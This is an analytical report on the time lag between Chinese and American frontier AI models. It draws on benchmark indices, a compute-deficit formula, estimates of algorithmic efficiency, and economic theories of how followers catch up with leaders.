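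Safety testing and legal uncertainty probably delay American releases more than Chinese ones. The testing adds an extra month or so, and scaling01 thinks legal uncertainty about models that could help with cyberattacks or weapons led OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back their most capable models in mid-2026. Both explanations are guesses from outside the companies, but either delay would make the published lag shorter than the real one.

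The choice of date on the follower's side usually makes the lag look longer. Raschka dates the follower's model from the day its developer publishes the weights. For K3.1 Pro this was 12 days after the model went on sale, so the lag came to 64 days instead of 52. The longer figure is correct for someone who wants to run the model on their own computers, but it overstates how far behind Moonshot is in what it can build.

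The measured lag also depends on whether it is counted from a model's announcement or its release. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking came out in July 2025 and scored slightly below o3 on the ECI. That is a lag of three to four months from o3's release, or at least seven from its announcement.

### Cost per task

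Benchmark scores usually don't reflect the cost of achieving them. A model can get better answers by reasoning longer, which costs more, so a follower that matches a leader's score at several times the cost has not fully caught up. scaling01 thinks the ECI understates the lag because Chinese models reason less efficiently than American ones.

The price data only partly support this. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that K3 cost $0.94 per task on its index, against $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.75 for Fable 5. But on the office projects, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that K3 took about two and a half times as long per task as Fable 5. K3 also produced almost three times as much text per task as Moonshot's previous model, K2.6.

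In April, DeepSeek was eight months behind the best model at any price, but it had no lag among inexpensive models. The only American model CAISI found with ability and price similar to V4 Pro's was GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026. V4 Pro scored slightly higher overall and was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more.

Taking cost into account can make the lag shorter or longer, depending on how the models are used. The Chinese models are closer than their scores suggest for a buyer with a fixed budget, but they may be further behind for a government that wants to run a very large number of AI agents at once, because a slow model with long outputs takes up more of a scarce stock of chips. Prices are also an imperfect guide to compute, since a company can sell below cost or add a large margin.

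### The course of the lag from 2023 to 2026

There is little evidence from before 2025, and estimates for the same model differ widely. Raschka rates Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the leading open-weight model of July 2024, level with GPT-4o, which puts it only 71 days behind. SemiAnalysis, using a different combination of tests, finds that open models did not catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI released in early 2023, until July 2024. Epoch AI's maximum lag of 14 months probably comes from this period, because later releases show shorter lags.

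Chinese developers then drew close around the turn of 2025. DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, came within two points of GPT-4o on SemiAnalysis's scale, seven months after GPT-4o's release. yaroslavvb instead finds the widest gap on record at that point, 9.8 months, because V3 matches only the older Claude 3 Opus on the Artificial Analysis index. Less than four weeks later, DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. Raschka puts R1 130 days behind, which is the time since OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview (a later section explains how DeepSeek followed it so quickly). The low point in January 2025 is fairly well supported, since Epoch AI also finds a minimum lag of about four months. It is less clear that the lag had been narrowing steadily before then. Chinese developers also gained ground in 2024 partly because, as SemiAnalysis points out, OpenAI spent much of that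 period making GPT-4 cheaper and faster instead of more capable.

Epoch AI's scores give a rough estimate of the lag since mid-2025. The table shows the time between each Chinese release and the first American release with a higher score. It leaves out GLM-5.1 because that model nearly tied with GPT-5. The last row is scaling01's estimate.

| Chinese model | Released | First American model above it | Lag at release |
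|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | o3 (April 2025) | 3.3 months |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | o3 (April 2025) | 7.5 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 5.7 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 5.0 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) | 4.4 months |

The gap widened after January 2025, mostly in the second half of the year. V3.2 scored less than a point above Qwen3, so the best Chinese score barely rose between July and December, while the American companies released GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. When Kimi K2 Thinking came out in November, CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model yet, but it scored no higher than Qwen3 on the ECI. Open-weight models were also well behind in AISI's hacking tests from 2025, by 6 to 10 months.

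The evidence for this widening is only moderately strong. The widening is measured from the low figure for Qwen3, which depends on dating o3 by its release. With o3 dated by its announcement, the lag was already seven months in July and grew to more than 11 by December. The Artificial Analysis index showed no lasting widening. yaroslavvb finds that the gap narrowed after DeepSeek V3 to between 2 and 3.5 months, and scaling01 finds that Moonshot and Z.ai have gained on that index faster than the American companies since about August to October 2025. Moonshot and Z.ai were the fastest-improving Chinese developers, so Chinese developers in general improved more slowly. Training on the leaders' outputs is one of several possible causes.

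The narrowing of the gap in the first half of 2026 is better supported than any other change in the record. On the ECI, the lag at release fell from 7.5 months in December to between four and five in July. AISI's figure for hacking fell to four or five months, and CAISI's overall estimate fell from eight months for V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best open-weight models six points behind GPT-5.5 in April, and K3 cut the gap to three points in July. These measures share some benchmarks, so they are not fully independent, and CAISI's change rests on two models from different companies. But all four moved in the same direction, and the lag shrank by roughly two or three months.

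The trend since July is much less certain. On the Progress Index, the lag when Moonshot published a model's weights fell by a month, from 95 days for K3 to 64 days for K3.1 Pro. By 3 December it had grown back to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. The lag usually grows between releases, so this rise is little evidence about the trend. The deficit of 11 to 12 points on the revised Intelligence Index suggests that Fable 5.2 may have widened the gap, but one American release and a new set of tests are not enough to establish another change in the trend.

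## What lag would the compute deficit produce by itself?

A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute should trail by about ten months if both use equally good methods, or by about seven months if those methods improve faster. The best Chinese models have usually trailed by four to eight months, so the compute deficit is large enough to produce the whole lag by itself, and perhaps a longer one.

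### From a deficit to a lag

Suppose capability depends only on effective compute, which is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose also that the leader and the follower always have equally efficient algorithms, and that the follower always has 1/R of the leader's compute. The follower's effective compute is then also 1/R of the leader's. The lag is the time the leader took to grow its effective compute from that level to its current one.

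Let g_c be the growth rate of compute and g_a the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, both in natural logarithms per year. If compute grows fivefold a year, for example, g_c is ln 5, or 1.61. In t years, the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of e^((g_c + g_a)t). The lag is the value of t at which this factor equals R:

lag = ln R / (g_c + g_a)

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the training compute of the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure, but a common estimate is that it improves threefold a year. If efficiency did not improve at all, a compute deficit of R = 10 would produce a lag of ln 10 / ln 5 = 1.43 years, or 17 months. With threefold improvement, the lag would be ln 10 / (ln 5 + ln 3) = 0.85 years, or ten months.

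The lag grows with the logarithm of R, so each doubling of R adds only about three months. Pilz and Khan's 80% interval for R, from 6 to 18, gives a lag of eight to 13 months, so a threefold uncertainty about the number of chips changes the lag by only five months.

Both developers follow the same curve of capability against effective compute, so the lag depends only on how long the leader took to get from the follower's point on that curve to the leader's own. The formula therefore has no term for how much capability each unit of effective compute adds.

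### Which growth rate to use

The growth rate should describe the same kind of compute as R. The fivefold rate is for training runs, while an R of 10 compares companies' whole compute budgets. However, those budgets seem to grow at a similar pace. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists compute spending as growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Chip performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year. If both companies benefit fully from that improvement, their compute grows between 4.5-fold and sixfold a year.

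Total computing capacity has grown more slowly, by 2.6-fold in the past year, and this is the better rate to use with a national deficit. Combined with threefold efficiency gains, it gives a lag of 12 months for an R of 8.1. That is longer than the ten months for the leading companies, even though the national deficit is smaller. The companies' figures are better for predicting the lag between the best models, because those companies train them.

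Slower growth lengthens the lag at the same R, and there are two reasons to expect growth to slow. The first is that training runs cannot keep getting longer. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* finds that the training time of leading models has grown 1.4-fold a year, and that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. The leaders should reach that limit around 2027. If nothing replaced this source of growth, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, and a tenfold deficit would produce a lag of nearly 12 months.

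The leading companies have also been taking a growing share of the world's chips. As Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out, this cannot continue indefinitely, and once it stops, their growth would depend on how fast the world makes chips. At a growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, the lag for R = 10 would be more than 13 months. The lag could therefore grow by three months without new export controls or any change in the deficit.

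### When the deficit is widening

So far R has been constant, which makes the backward-looking and forward-looking lags equal. If the two developers grow at different rates, the formula splits in two:

backward-looking lag = ln R / (leader's past growth rate)

forward-looking lag = ln R / (follower's future growth rate)

Both growth rates are for effective compute.

Suppose R is 10 today and the leader's compute continues to grow fivefold a year, but the follower's grows only threefold from now on. Efficiency improves threefold a year for both. The backward-looking lag is still ten months, because it depends on the leader's past growth, which hasn't changed. The forward-looking lag is 2.30 / (1.10 + 1.10) = 1.05 years, or nearly 13 months. After a year, R reaches about 17, and the backward-looking lag rises by a little over two months a year.

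In the extreme case, the follower gets no new compute and relies on better methods alone. It then needs 25 months to reach the leader's present level, and its lag grows by seven months every year.

Tighter export controls would reduce the follower's future compute growth, so the forward-looking lag would jump as soon as they took effect. The published figures are backward-looking and would hardly change for months. A short measured lag soon after a new rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule has failed.

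### Why efficiency gains do not close the deficit

If efficiency gains benefit leaders and followers equally, "a ten-fold compute gap stays a ten-fold compute gap", as Epoch AI puts it. The gains still shorten the lag, because each tenfold increase in effective compute takes the leader less time.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes this as two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021, so many more people could afford to do it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance. Someone with $1,000 in 2021 could train a better classifier than $1,000 bought in 2017, and someone with $1 million could train a better one still.

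The access effect makes news, for example when a small company matches last year's best model. The performance effect gets less attention but keeps the leaders ahead. In December 2024 DeepSeek reported training its V3 model for $5.6 million. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) argues that American companies with hundreds of thousands of advanced chips could use DeepSeek's discoveries to train stronger models, and may already have made those discoveries in private. It disputes some commentators' conclusion that chips mattered less than people had thought.

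Pilz and colleagues model how spending becomes AI performance. Hardware converts dollars into computing operations, algorithms convert operations into performance, and both conversions improve over time. Export controls keep Chinese developers from buying the newest chips legally, so they miss part of the improvement in hardware, but they can still adopt better algorithms.

Two conditions would break the symmetry. One is a ceiling on useful performance. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a leader in that field has little room to improve and everyone else catches up. The other is secrecy, which makes the leader the only one to benefit from its methods. The formula assumes that followers get methods immediately, so any delay in copying them would add to the lag.

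### How fast efficiency improves

Researchers infer algorithmic efficiency from how much less compute newer models need to match older ones. The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. By that estimate, the compute needed to reach a given performance halved roughly every eight months, a little under a threefold reduction each year. The 95% interval for the halving time was wide, from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

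A simpler method is to choose a level of capability, find the least compute any model had needed to reach it by each date, and measure how fast that minimum falls. The results vary enormously because there are few data points. When Ho and colleagues tried this as a check on their own sixfold estimate, they got anything from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold, and called the method quite unreliable. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly on roughly a fifth of the compute, by the estimates they used, probably because Grok 4 was an inefficient model. Treating that difference as a month of normal progress would imply a gain of more than 200-million-fold a year.

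MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses the same method with scores from the Artificial Analysis index. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a much lower estimate, based on the prices of running models. The price of a given benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year. Among open models, where competition keeps profit margins low, the efficiency gain is about threefold a year after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The newest estimate, in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), pools that result with three older ones and gets 2.5-fold, with a range from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the earlier literature and gives a personal best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold.

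The table shows what each rate implies for a tenfold deficit if compute grows fivefold a year.

| Source | Efficiency gain per year | Lag at R = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5-fold | 10.9 months |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3-fold | 10.2 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 8.1 months |
| Epoch AI (best guess) | 10-fold | 7.1 months |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 4.8 months |

The highest rate is probably wrong for this purpose. It tracks the model trained with the least compute at each capability level, and some of these models learn from the outputs of larger ones. Compute estimates for such a model usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model, so the saving appears to come from better methods. The follower does need less compute, but the leader gains no new capability, so this saving does not belong in a rate applied to both.

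The lowest rate is probably too low. Tadepalli gave half the weight to the cost of running models, because the aim was to estimate how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips could run. Another sixth went to an estimate designed to exclude gains that grow with scale. Most of the older estimates also miss improvements in post-training, the later stages of training in which models now learn to reason. The leaders' progress on the ECI has been faster since late 2024 without a matching acceleration in training compute, which suggests that these improvements have been large.

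Comparisons of individual models do not settle the matter either. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about the same training compute as GPT-3 and did far better on a broad test of knowledge, which implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year. A tenfold yearly gain would mean a millionfold gain in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet their designs are not very different. Epoch AI thinks better training data may explain much of the gain, since developers have replaced raw web pages with filtered and often machine-written text.

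A rate between threefold and tenfold seems reasonable, which puts the lag at seven to ten months. At the tenfold rate, the compute deficit by itself would produce the seven-month average lag that Chinese models have had since 2023, without the followers needing any special advantage. At the threefold rate, a seven-month lag corresponds to an effective R of about 5, so the followers must have made up half of a tenfold deficit in some other way. The lag of about five months in mid-2026 is harder to explain by compute alone, because it implies an effective R of 5 even at the tenfold rate and 3 at the threefold rate.

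### Gains that grow with scale

The formula also assumes that a better method saves the follower and the leader the same proportion of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small language models with and without the main inventions of the past decade. Most of the inventions saved little compute. A set of refinements together cut the compute needed by less than a factor of ten, and the factor was about the same for larger and smaller models.

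The exception was the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM after 2017. Its advantage grew with scale. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023 gives a 352-fold saving. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and data contributed a further factor of 3.7, and everything else contributed a factor of 2.6. The total saving is the product of these three factors, about 3,360-fold, and 88% of it on a logarithmic scale depends on the size of the training run. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, tiny by current standards, the total was only about 20-fold.

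On this evidence, a developer with more compute has gained more from the same published ideas. But the lag depends on how much the leader's methods have improved since it had the follower's present amount of compute, not on the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, which a Chinese follower also has. If the leader has mostly been giving the same design more compute, its methods were equally good then, and the gains from scale drop out of g_a. That leaves the 2.6-fold gain over 11 years, or about 9% a year, and the lag for R = 10 rises to 16 months.

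This is close to the 17 months from compute alone and about twice any lag that Chinese developers have recently had, so it is best treated as an upper limit. The experiments did not vary the training data or cover post-training, which is where much recent progress seems to have come from. The largest Transformer tested had only 29 million parameters, so Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate to training runs more than ten thousand times larger. The 2024 study of 231 models judged the same effect negligible, but newer models in such data also tend to be larger, which makes it hard to separate gains from time and gains from scale.

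*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version of the problem with a simple formula:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only while A is smaller than T. If a leader has T = 100 and a follower has T = 10, raising A from 50 to 80 raises the leader's capability from 5,000 to 8,000 but leaves the follower's at 100. The follower cannot benefit from the better algorithms until it has more compute.

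The same work also offers an explanation that is more hopeful for followers. Researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected training runs to keep growing. In that case the bias towards scale comes from what researchers looked for, and a developer short of chips could look for methods that work well with little compute.

### Diminishing returns

Some researchers expect the compute deficit to matter less and less. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare the leaders with a "meek" developer that never spends more than $1,000 on training a model. They measure performance by loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, and use a standard relation between loss L and effective compute C:

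L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The rest shrinks as compute grows, but more and more slowly. For all developers, hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms improve 2.8-fold. The leader also raises its spending about 3.6-fold a year.

The gap in loss between the leader and its followers grows for about three years, then shrinks because the leader has so little loss left to remove. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that even a company whose compute grows exponentially faster than everyone else's will eventually have little advantage.

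In the same model, the lag in time keeps growing even as the gap in loss shrinks. When the gap in loss peaks at about 0.20, the meek developer is 1.6 years behind. After ten years, the gap has fallen to 0.09, but the developer is nearly five years behind. Chinese developers are in a much better position, since their compute is growing too. If R stayed at 10, the removable part of the follower's loss would always be 43% larger than the leader's, so the gap in loss would shrink towards zero while the lag stayed the same. Diminishing returns therefore affect how much a lag matters, but they are no reason to expect a shorter one.

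Whether a small gap in loss matters depends on the task. The original paper concedes that a small gap may hide a large difference in ability, especially where AI systems compete against each other. It also leaves open whether the argument holds for reinforcement learning, in which models can learn things that are not in human text. Its evidence from real models is mixed. Performance at a fixed low price had been catching up with the leaders, but the gap was constant or growing for models of a fixed size.

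A follow-up paper, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), shows that the conclusion depends on the measure. Developers' scores must eventually converge on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers, but usually do not on a measure without one. The paper's example is two software engineers who use AI agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants it to be right each time. Once cheap models are almost always right, this engineer has no reason to pay for a better one. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task, and will always get more from the model with more compute.

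The same results can support both views. Suppose a follower's model is right 98% of the time and the leader's 99%. They differ by only one percentage point, but the follower makes twice as many errors. Under the usual scaling relation, it would need about 90 times as much compute to halve them. The ECI has no upper limit and rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, so a constant deficit should produce a constant gap in ECI scores.

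Fogelson and colleagues conclude that where a capability matters only up to some threshold, such as being able to guide a novice through making a weapon, export controls delay a rival but cannot stop it. Where more capability is always better, controls can preserve an advantage for as long as the difference in compute lasts. Even gaps that eventually close usually widen first.

### Does more compute predict better models?

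If compute largely determines capability, developers with more of it should have better models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) tested this on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It used a regression to divide each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, into four parts: training compute, progress shared by the whole field, the developer's own methods, and factors specific to that model.

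Ten times as much compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, so if a leader scores 80%, an otherwise identical model with a tenth of the compute should score about 64%. At the top of the field, compute accounted for 80 to 90% of performance. Between Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best models at the start and end of the period, training compute grew about 5,000-fold, while shared progress was equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

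That result explains how the best models improved over time, but it is less useful for explaining why one developer is ahead of another at a given date, which is what matters for the lag. Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models and 45% among the major developers. Developers also differed greatly in how efficiently they used compute. Small developers would have needed 60 times as much compute as Microsoft to get the same results, and 2.3 times as much as DeepSeek. Even within one company, models near the top of the efficiency range were 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom. A single good training run can therefore make up for a tenfold compute deficit, though a developer cannot count on having such a run.

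The high share for compute at the top is also less certain than it looks. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, so the data use an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, which is 60 times Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5. If the GPT-4.5 estimate is much too high, the regression overstates compute's share. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without such estimates and still found that compute mattered most, but that version leaves out most of the leading closed models. They also excluded reasoning models, which have led the field since late 2024.

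Compute can be a poor predictor of an individual company's results. Meta is one of the world's largest buyers of AI chips, and its Hyperion data centre should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, more than twice as many as today's largest known site. Yet in November 2026 Artificial Analysis gave Meta's Muse Wonder a score of 44 on its Intelligence Index, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The 44 does not cover Muse Wonder Full, a stronger version. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 11 or 12 points behind the top closed models in early December, which would put it well ahead of Muse Wonder if both scores come from the same version of the index.

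ByteDance is a similar case in China. Its Seed division has about ten times DeepSeek's compute, so the formula predicts a ten-month lead over DeepSeek. There is no sign of one. The Chinese models that came closest to the American leaders between July 2025 and July 2026 were from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Epoch AI suspects that ByteDance's Doubao Pro and xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 all used their compute inefficiently.

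This may be partly because a company's total chip count is a poor measure of the compute it uses for its best models. Meta and ByteDance both run enormous social networks, and they probably use many of their chips to select videos and advertisements. But this cannot explain Grok 4, for which the estimate covers the training run itself. Some companies get less from their compute because of weaker data, weaker methods or poor decisions.

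Several developers with a great deal of compute have produced mediocre models, but no Chinese developer has taken the overall lead with a tenth of the leaders' compute, although Moonshot briefly came second on one index. Compute seems to be necessary for leading but not sufficient. The formula should therefore work better for the gap between the best developers on each side, who have shown they can use their chips well, than for a company chosen for the size of its budget.

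## How fast do methods spread from leaders to followers?

New AI methods have usually reached competitors within months, although some took a year or two. The basic lag formula assumes methods arrive immediately. A six-month delay would add two to four months to the lag that a tenfold compute deficit produces. This delay makes it even harder to explain why Chinese developers have trailed by so little.

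### Adding a delay to the formula

The diffusion delay, d, is the time from when the leader first uses a method to when the follower has a model that uses it. The leader's first use may come long before the public hears of the method.

With a delay, the follower has 1/R of the leader's compute and the algorithmic efficiency that the leader had d years ago. The leader's effective compute is therefore larger by a factor of R × e^(g_a d). It grows at the rate g_c + g_a, so the lag is:

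lag = (ln R + g_a d) / (g_c + g_a)

If R = 10, compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency improves threefold a year, the lag without a delay is ten months. With a six-month delay, it is (2.30 + 1.10 × 0.5) / (1.61 + 1.10) = 1.05 years, or nearly 13 months. The table also shows the lag if efficiency improves tenfold a year.

| Diffusion delay | Lag, threefold efficiency gain | Lag, tenfold efficiency gain |
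|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2 months | 7.1 months |
| 3 months | 11.4 months | 8.8 months |
| 6 months | 12.6 months | 10.6 months |
| 12 months | 15.1 months | 14.1 months |

The lag grows by less than the delay because the follower is late only in adopting methods, and better methods account for only part of the leader's growth. At the threefold rate, better methods account for about two-fifths of that growth, so a six-month delay adds 2.4 months to the lag.

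Faster progress in methods helps a follower much less when copying is slow. With no delay, increasing progress from threefold to tenfold shortens the lag by three months, but with a year's delay it shortens the lag by only one month. If the delay were longer than 17 months, the lag that compute alone would produce, faster progress would lengthen the lag.

If methods took six months to reach Chinese developers, those developers' average lag of seven months would imply an effective R of only about 3 at either rate of efficiency growth. The longer methods take to spread, the more the followers must have gained in some other way.

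### Catching up in economic history

Economists have long studied leaders and followers, mostly by comparing countries. In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, Gerschenkron (1962) disputed Marx's claim that an industrial country shows less developed ones their own future. Countries that industrialised late often did it differently, and at a different speed.

Gerschenkron's central idea is that latecomers find substitutes for things the pioneer had but they lack (Fishlow 2003, *Alexander Gerschenkron*). England could rely on markets, but Germany needed large banks to raise capital for industry, and Russia needed the state. Latecomers also borrowed advanced technology instead of developing their own, and they grew in sudden spurts. Fishlow objects that Gerschenkron paid too little attention to the many countries that never caught up.

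Chinese developers seem to have made a substitution of this kind. Language models use a mechanism called attention to relate each piece of a text to the others, and the computation this takes rises steeply with the length of the text. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, who said that Chinese developers had cut the complexity of these calculations about tenfold because they could not simply use more chips, as American companies at first did. The reduction applies to only one part of a model's work, so it does not make the whole model ten times as efficient.

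*Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind* (Abramovitz, 1986) explains why followers can grow faster than leaders. A leading country's machines were the best available when it bought them, so replacing one brings only the improvements made since then. A follower's machines were already out of date when they were new, so replacing one with the best current machine brings a larger gain. These gains shrink as the follower catches up. AI developers replace their models every few months, so old methods should be replaced much sooner than in factories.

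Being behind is not enough to make a follower catch up quickly, however. Abramovitz argues that a country grows fast when it is "technologically backward but socially advanced", with an educated workforce and experience of running and financing large firms. He concedes that nobody knows how to measure this "social capability". Something similar may explain why Amazon and Meta have trailed despite their huge stocks of chips, while Moonshot has come close to the leaders with far fewer. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026), in *Technology and Economic Development*, add that the leaders' technology may not suit a follower's needs. For example, a training method that helps only on a very large cluster would be of little use to a company that cannot get one.

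History is only partly encouraging for followers. Abramovitz compared output per hour in 16 industrial countries from 1870 to 1979 and found that those that started lower almost always grew faster, with a rank correlation of −0.97 between starting level and growth. But on average the other countries did not narrow the gap with the United States in more than a century. One reason Abramovitz gives is that the most promising technology of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries favoured large-scale production, which suited a country with a large home market and plentiful resources. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar advantage of scale in AI. The sample also makes catching up look easier than it is, because all 16 countries had successfully industrialised.

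*Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth* (Barro and Sala-i-Martin, 1995) attributes the slowdown to the cost of copying, which rises as the follower catches up and is lower than the cost of inventing only over some range. In AI, a follower can start with published methods but later has to work out those that the leaders keep secret.

### A model with a steady lag

In *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, Nelson and Phelps (1966) had already expressed catching up as an equation. They had noticed that better-educated American farmers adopted new techniques sooner, and they wanted to know what this meant for economic growth.

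Their simplest model has a fixed delay, like d, between the creation of a technique and its use. They were not satisfied with it, because people should adopt techniques faster when they have more to gain. In their second model, the follower closes a share φ of the gap per year:

dA/dt = φ(T − A)

Here A is the follower's level of technology and T is the leader's, which grows at the rate g. Dividing both sides by A gives the follower's growth rate, φ(T − A)/A. If the follower is growing faster than the leader, the gap shrinks relative to A and the follower slows down. If it is growing more slowly, the gap widens and the follower speeds up. Its growth rate therefore settles at g, and from then on:

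g = φ(T/A − 1), so T/A = 1 + g/φ

The steady lag is the time the leader took to grow by this factor. Setting e^(g × lag) equal to 1 + g/φ gives:

lag = ln(1 + g/φ) / g

To apply this to AI methods, let A and T stand for algorithmic efficiency, and let g be 1.1, which is threefold growth a year. If φ = 1, an improvement takes a year to spread on average. The leader is then 2.1 times as efficient as the follower, and the lag is ln(2.1)/1.1 = 0.67 years, or about eight months. If φ = 2, an improvement takes six months to spread on average, and the lag is about five months. The steady lag is shorter than the average delay because some improvements spread quickly, and the newest ones are the largest when technology grows exponentially.

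These are lags in methods alone, so they are estimates of d. For a tenfold compute deficit, a d of eight months gives a total lag of more than 13 months, and a d of five months gives about 12 months.

The model predicts a stable lag. With φ = 1, a follower that started with a tenth of the leader's efficiency would reach 43% of the leader's level after a year, close to the 48% at which it would settle. If progress sped up from threefold to tenfold a year, the leader's efficiency advantage would grow from 2.1-fold to 3.3-fold, but the lag would shrink from eight months to six.

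It also predicts that the follower never overtakes the leader. As A approaches T, there is less left to copy, and the follower's extra growth disappears. A higher φ only brings the follower closer.

Since 2023, the lag has stayed between four and 14 months and no Chinese developer has taken the overall lead, which fits both predictions. But this is weak support for the model, because a constant compute deficit with no copying delay would produce the same pattern. In the model, the follower is also assumed only to copy, so it can never overtake the leader. In the original paper, T was the level that technology would reach if all existing knowledge spread instantly, not the level of a leading country. Even the most advanced country could be below T, so a follower that also invents could pass the leader.

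### How long reproduction has taken

Other developers took between one and two years to follow OpenAI with models like GPT-3. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020. The South Korean company Naver announced a Korean-language model of similar size a year later, and Meta released OPT-175B, which it designed to match GPT-3, in May 2022. OpenAI had explained GPT-3's design in its paper, so much of the delay probably came from the cost of training such a large model and from doubts about whether it was worth the money.

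AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took much less time to copy. Epoch AI recounts that a small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months, knowing the outline of its design but not its exact architecture or training method. Google DeepMind published those details in July 2021, on the same day that the team published its own system, RoseTTAFold. RoseTTAFold used roughly half the training compute and scored about 80% on a test of how well predicted shapes match real ones, against 90% for AlphaFold 2. The team had copied most of the advance with very little information, but the remaining ten-point gap was substantial.

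More recent cases point to shorter delays. Several companies followed OpenAI's first reasoning model with their own within months. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, an article in the newsletter AI Proem, reports that people in the Chinese AI industry said Z.ai had built GLM-5 on the design of DeepSeek-V3.2, though the newsletter could not verify this. If so, Z.ai adopted the design within about three months of its full release in December 2025. However, DeepSeek-V3.2 is an open-weight model, which makes it much easier to copy than a closed one.

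These cases probably make diffusion look faster than it is. Each delay is counted from the day the leader made its work public, although the leader was already using the method. The cases also leave out methods that followers have failed to copy or don't know about. Even a follower that understood a new method at once would have to train a model with it, which Epoch AI suggests might take three months.

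A delay of three to eight months therefore seems reasonable for an important method. Combined with a tenfold compute deficit, this gives a total lag of nine to 13 months, which is longer than the measured lag of four to eight months.

### How methods get out

Published papers used to carry most of the important ideas. Google's researchers, for example, published the Transformer in 2017. The leaders have since become more secretive. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, architecture and training method. Barro and Sala-i-Martin's theory suggests why. When the law protects ideas poorly, leaders have too little incentive to invent and followers too much incentive to copy, so a company that wants to profit from an idea has good reason to hide it.

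Secrecy should lengthen d, but there is no sign of this in the measured lag, which shrank in the first half of 2026. One possible reason is that followers have other ways to learn.

Open weights reveal a model's architecture and let other developers start from its trained parameters. Someone at a Chinese company told AI Proem that months of in-house experiments could turn out worse than waiting for DeepSeek's next model. Because the best American models are closed, open weights mostly spread methods among Chinese developers and from them to everyone else. Developers who start from an existing model still need to do further work. Moonshot started Kimi K2.5 from its own earlier model and trained it on about 15 trillion more tokens (small pieces of text or images).

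Suppliers of training data are a less obvious channel. According to AI Proem's contacts, a leading American company might pay about $10 million for expertly labelled examples and one or two months of exclusive use. After that, Chinese developers can allegedly buy part of the same data for $1 million to $2 million. In this account, being "months behind" means waiting for the exclusive period to end, buying the data and training on it. These figures are hearsay too, but the delay they describe depends on contracts and has little to do with research quality.

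Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs, and some have moved from OpenAI to smaller companies such as France's Mistral AI. But such movement between employers probably helps the leaders more than Chinese followers. Epoch AI finds that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

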